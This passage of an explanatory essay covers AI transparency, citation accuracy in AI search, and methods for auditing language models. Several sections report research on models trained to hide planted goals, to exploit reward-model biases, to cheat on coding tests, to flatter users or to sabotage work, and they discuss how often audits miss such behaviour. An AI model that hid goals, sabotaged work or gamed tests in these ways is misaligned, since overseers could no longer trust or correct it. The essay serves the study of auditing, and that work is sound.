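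People who find an error may still fail to fix it. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners made charts with ChatGPT and rarely tried to verify the data. One participant asked for a small change to make a chart easier to read, and it "completely wrecked the entire chart." This is a good reason to rerun all the payslips after each edit, not just the one that failed.

### A reader checking a cited search answer

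A reader who asks a search engine how long a missed payment stays on a credit file must decide whether to believe the answer or open the source. This is probably the most common of the four settings. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, reach more than two billion people, some of whom may not realize that AI wrote the answers.

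Citations help only if they support the claim. In March 2025, the Tow Center at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time, and Columbia Journalism Review notes that they also made up links. Readers can easily notice a broken link. In newer systems, the link usually works and leads to a page on the right subject, but the page often doesn't support the claim, which is harder to notice.

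Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured this for 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports. Here are five of them:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
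| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The citations became less reliable when the models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources wouldn't have noticed the problem.

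These figures may be too pessimistic. A language model judged the support and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although some citations may have been meant only for the last one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another test in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a third test, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

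All these tests came before GPT-6 Astra, and they differ too much to give a single error rate. But even if 94% of citations support their claims, a report with 50 citations would have about three that don't. A supported claim can also be false if the source is unreliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) found that GPT-4o cited unreliable sources more often on sensitive topics.

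People are more likely to read evidence when it is right in front of them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI got wrong. Two evidence documents were available in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In the experiment with Theta, people clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time.

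With the evidence available, explanations didn't significantly increase overreliance. People accepted 39.5% of wrong verdicts when they saw an ordinary explanation, 32.1% when the explanation covered the AI's uncertainty, and 35.5% when there was no explanation. But participants could reject a verdict by choosing "do more research" without having to do any, and being careful takes much more effort in real life. Explanations also made people less thorough. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% with one.

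Checking every claim in a long answer is hard. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an answer into claims and matches each one to evidence in the source papers. In the study, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and with ordinary citations. PaperTrail lowered the researchers' trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, a medium-sized effect. But they did not edit the text more. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it.

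More than half the participants mentioned the limit of about 20 minutes per task, and some complained that the software was slow. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a small change in behavior. Still, it suggests that people can become more suspicious of a text without acting on that suspicion.

### A clinician or loan officer who must justify a decision

A doctor or loan officer has to decide whether to accept a recommendation and then give a reason that the patient or applicant can challenge. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue that feature attribution suits this job poorly. A nurse who reads that age contributed +0.12 and kidney function +0.15 to a recommended dose still doesn't know why the new dose makes medical sense. Meske and colleagues want language models to explain recommendations in terms of medical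 reasoning and the patient's situation.

This account of what staff want is sensible, but it is based on interviews with six nurses and six AI experts and on observations of the nurses at work. The study produced ten design principles, and nobody has yet tested whether following them leads to better decisions. The experiments with Theta and GPT-4o give reason for caution, because fluent, sensible explanations led people in those experiments to accept more wrong answers.

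There is better evidence for showing people similar past cases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment in which people made decisions with help from older, simpler classifiers, on tables of personal data and on written biographies. Showing similar examples improved people's decisions, but highlighting the important features didn't. The bank could show the loan officer several past applicants with similar finances and what happened to their loans. But the experiment didn't use expert participants or language models, so the bank would need to test this with its own staff.

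The loan officer should justify the decision with facts that someone can check without the tool. Suppose the bank's limit for debt payments is 40% of income, and an applicant pays £1,300 a month out of £3,000. That is 43%, which is a valid reason to refuse, whatever happened inside the model. The tool's account of its reasoning is a much weaker basis, because it may leave out what influenced the recommendation.

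A valid reason can still hide unfair treatment. If the tool recommends refusal at 43% in one postcode but not in another, the process is discriminatory even though every refusal letter is accurate. An explanation of a single case can't reveal this, so the bank has to run many applications twice, changing only the postcode, and compare the recommendations.

### An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release

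An auditor has to recommend whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back. This requires evidence about how the model behaves in many situations, including ones nobody has thought of, so explaining a single answer is of little use.

Tests of what the model does are the most direct evidence, but they can miss rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million uses. This bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

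There is some evidence that tools that read activations can help find problems, but much less that they can help rule them out. In Anthropic's auditing game, an auditor with natural language autoencoders found the planted goal at most 15% of the time. Suppose an auditor with a 15% success rate thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. If the auditor searches and finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 8.6%. A hidden goal in a real model may be easier or harder to find than a planted one, so the success rate on real models is uncertain.

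Readable reasoning helps monitors catch misbehavior, but finding none in the reasoning is only weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

### Why agents need logs

An agent's result depends on tools, other models and many steps. Liao and Wortman Vaughan warn that changing any component can change how the whole application behaves, so an explanation of one model's output may miss the cause, as it would for the agent that misread a salary.

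*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems in which an orchestrator coordinates several agents that divide the work. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was citation errors by the orchestrator rather than facts invented elsewhere in the system. The system with smaller models invented facts at every stage. Both problems appear in the finished report as unsupported claims, but they need different repairs. Repairs based on the tracing raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points, a useful but modest gain.

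A log should record what each tool received and returned, what the agents passed to one another, and the version of each model and instruction used. Ordinary software writes the log, so unlike a model's own explanation, it can't contain a justification made up afterwards. The log also lets the bank test whether an error caused a refusal. The bank can correct the salary at the step where the agent misread it, then rerun the remaining steps several times. If the refusals become approvals, the misreading caused the decision.

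But a log of the agent's actions doesn't show why it misread the salary. Few people would read a full log of 150 tool calls, so software should flag suspicious steps, such as a number that changes between two documents. The case for logs rests mainly on reasoning, since none of the experiments above compared people who read logs with people who read explanations.

### Who has to do the checking?

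One objection to transparency is that it can shift work and blame onto users. A company that provides 50 links can say that the reader should have checked them, but checking them at two minutes each would take 100 minutes. The NASA researchers had the evidence, the expertise and good reason for doubt, and they still left most of the text unchanged. A clear explanation of a loan refusal also doesn't change the decision for the applicant.

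Better habits would help some users. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that sometimes gave them false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task first. But a bank can't depend on every loan officer being careful when tired.

Supporters of transparency can reply that it was never meant to work alone. Liao and Wortman Vaughan's definition includes helping people control a model's outputs, and they note that people affected by a model may need information to understand their recourse, meaning how they can challenge or correct a decision. For the loan officer, control means being able to correct the salary, rerun the tool and overrule it without being punished for working slowly. For the applicant, recourse means seeing the salary figure the bank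 used, sending proof of the right one and having a person reconsider the decision.

This is a good reply, and it may also be a reason to move some of the checking back to the companies. Onweller and colleagues' software opens each cited page and tests whether it supports the claim, and a search company could run the same check before showing the answer. Recourse is also limited, because many people who are wrongly refused will never appeal. The bank would have to review a random sample of refusals itself to find those cases.

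## How can researchers test whether a transparency method works?

An explanation can help a loan officer or an auditor only if it is correct. Researchers usually can't check this directly because they don't know the true cause of a model's output, so they rely on five kinds of indirect test. Tools that read activations have sometimes helped auditors find behaviors that researchers planted in a model. But in a large 2026 test on behaviors that arose naturally, the tools were no better than reading the transcript.

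Suppose a model declines an application, and one transparency method attributes the decision to the applicant's debt while another attributes it to their postcode. Researchers have no record of what caused the decision to check these explanations against, and the more plausible explanation isn't always faithful to how the model reached its decision.

### Randomizing weights and deleting parts

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test for the heat maps that explain image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew each map. If a map reflected what the network had learned, it should have changed completely. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, kept producing nearly the same map, apparently because they mostly traced edges in the picture.

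This test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't prove that a method works. A thermometer that shows the same temperature in a freezer and an oven is broken, but one whose reading changes can still be wrong by ten degrees. The comparison of trained SAEs with partly random ones applied a similar idea to a newer tool.

In a deletion test, researchers remove the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. If removing the postcode turns a refusal into an approval, the postcode mattered in that case. But deletion, like feature attribution, can leave a prompt that nobody would write, and it misses duplicated information.

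One remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers delete the parts that the method ranks highest from every training example, then train a new network on the result, so that gaps in the input are no longer unusual. However, this tests the new network instead of the one that needed explaining, and retraining a large language model would cost far too much.

Sarpong and Commey report that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of reasonable properties. A ranking of methods therefore depends partly on which property the test measures.

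### Are SAE benchmarks reliable?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin repeated each test five times on the same SAE, tracked the scores while other SAEs trained, and checked some of the scores using artificial data whose real features were known.

Two measures failed, both of them deletion tests. "Spurious correlation removal" starts with a probe that has learned a false link, for example because every doctor in its training data was a man. The test deletes the SAE features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. "Targeted probe perturbation" deletes the features that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks whether this harms that probe more than it harms probes for other professions.

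When the software deleted 500 features, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell as the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained, as if training made them worse. On the artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation was also very noisy, and at one setting the standard deviation across identical runs was 23% of the average score.

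The most reliable measure was a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, but even this could not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four closely related designs three times each. The differences between designs were clearly larger than chance on only seven of 34 scores, and on several others a different design did best in each round of training. A small improvement on one of these scores in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a new SAE is better.

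### Predicting what the model will do

A correct explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large test on this principle. Their software looks for odd behavior in a model's answers to real users' prompts. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

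In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program and gave the range of the program's random numbers as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 answers contained the mistake, so the original names had probably misled the model.

For each edit, the researchers asked whether it would substantially change the behavior. They counted the answer as yes if the behavior's rate had moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it had moved by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the answer was yes. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times.

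None of these tools improved the predictions. This result held for two target models, when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better ways to use the tools. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but the transcript already showed both. Among the edits that mattered, the autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

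This is good evidence because the researchers measured every outcome. However, it covers mostly simple behaviors, and the tools could only read activations, not change them. In an accompanying post, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards apply such tools to more sophisticated behavior, often to describe what a model believed. They still advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who only read the transcript, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added.

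An explanation can also pass a prediction test without identifying the real cause. For example, it might attribute a decision to short credit histories when the model based it on age.

### Planting a behavior and looking for it

Researchers can train a model to behave in a particular way, so that they know what a transparency method should find. In its 2025 auditing game, Anthropic trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to answers that recommended films. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit such biases and to hide that it was doing so.

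Three of the four human teams succeeded, which shows that an audit can work. But four results are too few to rank the tools, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating the game with AI agents, which can start each run without knowing the answer. A single agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded in 42%. These figures may be too high because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents.

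In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 with a simpler training method. One way to expose such a model is to have it continue a text that describes "the assistant" in the third person. This revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's version, but almost never in the Llama version. A tool's score can therefore depend on both the goal and how researchers planted it.

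*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) may be the largest comparison of auditing tools so far. It has 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. The behaviors include flattering users and secretly favoring Russia's interests, and all the models were trained not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the planted behavior per run.

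An agent that could only chat with the target model found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many pieces of raw text for the target to continue, which didn't require access to the target's internals. On the easiest group of models, tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

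Some tools found useful evidence that the agent then failed to use. One planted behavior was cheating on impossible coding tasks by writing in the answers the tests expected. An SAE surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A low score can therefore reflect the agent's skill as well as the tool's quality. The benchmark also has no harmless models, so it can't measure how often a tool leads an agent to wrongly accuse one.

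### Gains over a strong baseline

The most practical test is whether a tool does a job better than the best cheap alternative. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule based on up to four of ten facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. This is how often it was right:

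| What the agent had | No training in explaining | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching, a gradient-based attribution method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
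| No agent: a vote among simple rules | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked best. When they didn't, relevance patching worked best, and SAEs and circuit tracing added nothing reliable. The last row is an ordinary program that took a majority vote among rules consistent with the ten decisions. The program had the advantage of being given the form of the rule, but it came within about three percentage points of relevance patching without looking inside the model, which makes the gain from relevance patching less impressive.

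Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a more realistic task. A researcher had two hours to classify five versions of Claude, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its own work. The researcher classified all five correctly. The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, and the researcher identified the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

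The two harmless models strengthen this result, because an auditor who flagged every model would have failed. But the experiment had only one human auditor and five models, and the saboteurs were not trained to hide their behavior.

### Planted behaviors can mislead

Planting a behavior in a model doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B against criteria set in advance. Each model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find. This doesn't overturn AuditBench's main results, which come from versions built on Llama.

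The training method also changes the scores, even when the behavior is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time on average. They identified it 11% of the time when the researchers mixed it into a model's ordinary post-training, which is probably more realistic, and 16% of the time when a model had picked it up by imitating another model's answers.

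Planting can also damage a model in ways that affect how well the tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that Pando's models had become worse at ordinary conversation and that their reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. The logit lens, which translates activations directly into words, improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. Pando's results may therefore understate how well the logit lens works.

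These two studies suggest that scores on planted behaviors can be wrong in opposite directions. More realistic training made quirks harder for activation oracles to find, while less damage made them easier to read with the logit lens. Nobody yet knows whether the scores are generally too high or too low.

### How many models does a trial need?

Suppose a company tests a new auditing tool on 80 models, each with one planted behavior, and splits them randomly into two groups. Auditors with the tool find the behavior in 24 of 40 models (60%), while auditors without it find the behavior in 18 of 40 (45%). The difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by luck if someone repeated the trial, is:

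√(0.60 × 0.40 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) = 0.11

The plausible range extends about two standard errors either side of the result, from −7 to +37 points. The tool could be anything from slightly harmful to excellent, so researchers learn little from the trial.

Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For a true gain of 15 points, each group would need:

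n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170 models

That is 340 models in total, six times as many as AuditBench has. Detecting smaller gains takes far more models. A trial with one audit per model would need about 850 models per group to detect a rise from 40.2% to 46.9%, the average gain from activation tools on AuditBench's easiest models.

Auditing the same model repeatedly adds less evidence than it seems to. AuditBench runs each tool 16 times on each of 56 models, which gives 896 results per tool, but the models cover only 14 behaviors. A tool that happens to work well on three of those behaviors could look good in general.

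It is more efficient to test each model both with and without the tool, using a different auditor each time. Suppose the auditors find the behavior both times in 16 of 40 models, only with the tool in eight, only without it in two, and neither time in 14. The totals are again 24 with the tool and 18 without it, but the standard error falls to about 7.5 points because differences in difficulty between models add less noise.

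### A study that could support broader claims

Even a precise result applies only to the models, tasks and people in the trial. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a method of training models to explain themselves improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on a more general set of questions.

A broader study might cover three model families, three languages and three groups of users, such as programmers, loan officers and auditors. Each group could do three tasks: deciding whether to accept an answer, predicting the effect of an edited prompt, and finding a planted fault. Running 340 sessions for each of the 81 combinations would take 27,540 sessions in total.

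Researchers could instead spread 1,020 sessions evenly across the combinations. Each language, model family, task and group of users would still have 340 sessions, half with the tool and half without. This could show whether a gain of 15 points holds in Hindi or among loan officers, but not whether it holds for loan officers working in Hindi.

Researchers should publish the tool's settings, the baselines, the time limits and the measure of success before they start, so that they can't later choose the comparison that most favors the tool. The baselines should get as much time and money as the tool. If the tool reads activations, the baselines should include reading the transcript and having a second model write test prompts. The study should also include some harmless models, behaviors planted by several training methods, and natural behaviors whose causes researchers have confirmed by editing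 prompts. Researchers should hold back at least one model family until the tool is final.

The first obstacle is access, because outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models. They mostly study open models, often very small ones. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing a deliberately altered model with the original, but an auditor of a real model often has no clean version to compare it with.

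Paying human auditors is also expensive. A full investigation of one behavior with Karvonen and colleagues' software costs only $1 to $2, but 1,020 auditing sessions would each take an hour of professional work. AI agents could replace some of the auditors, but Anthropic found that its agents sometimes failed in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track during long investigations.

Models also change quickly. AuditBench came out in February 2026, but its main models are based on Llama 3.3, released in 2024. Researchers usually have to train a new SAE or activation oracle for each model, so the model may be out of date before they finish a large study of the tool.

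The hardest problem is that planted behaviors may differ from natural ones. Adding natural behaviors to the study helps only partly, because the ones that researchers can confirm by editing a prompt tend to be simple. When a hidden goal arises on its own, researchers have no known correct answer to check a method's results against.
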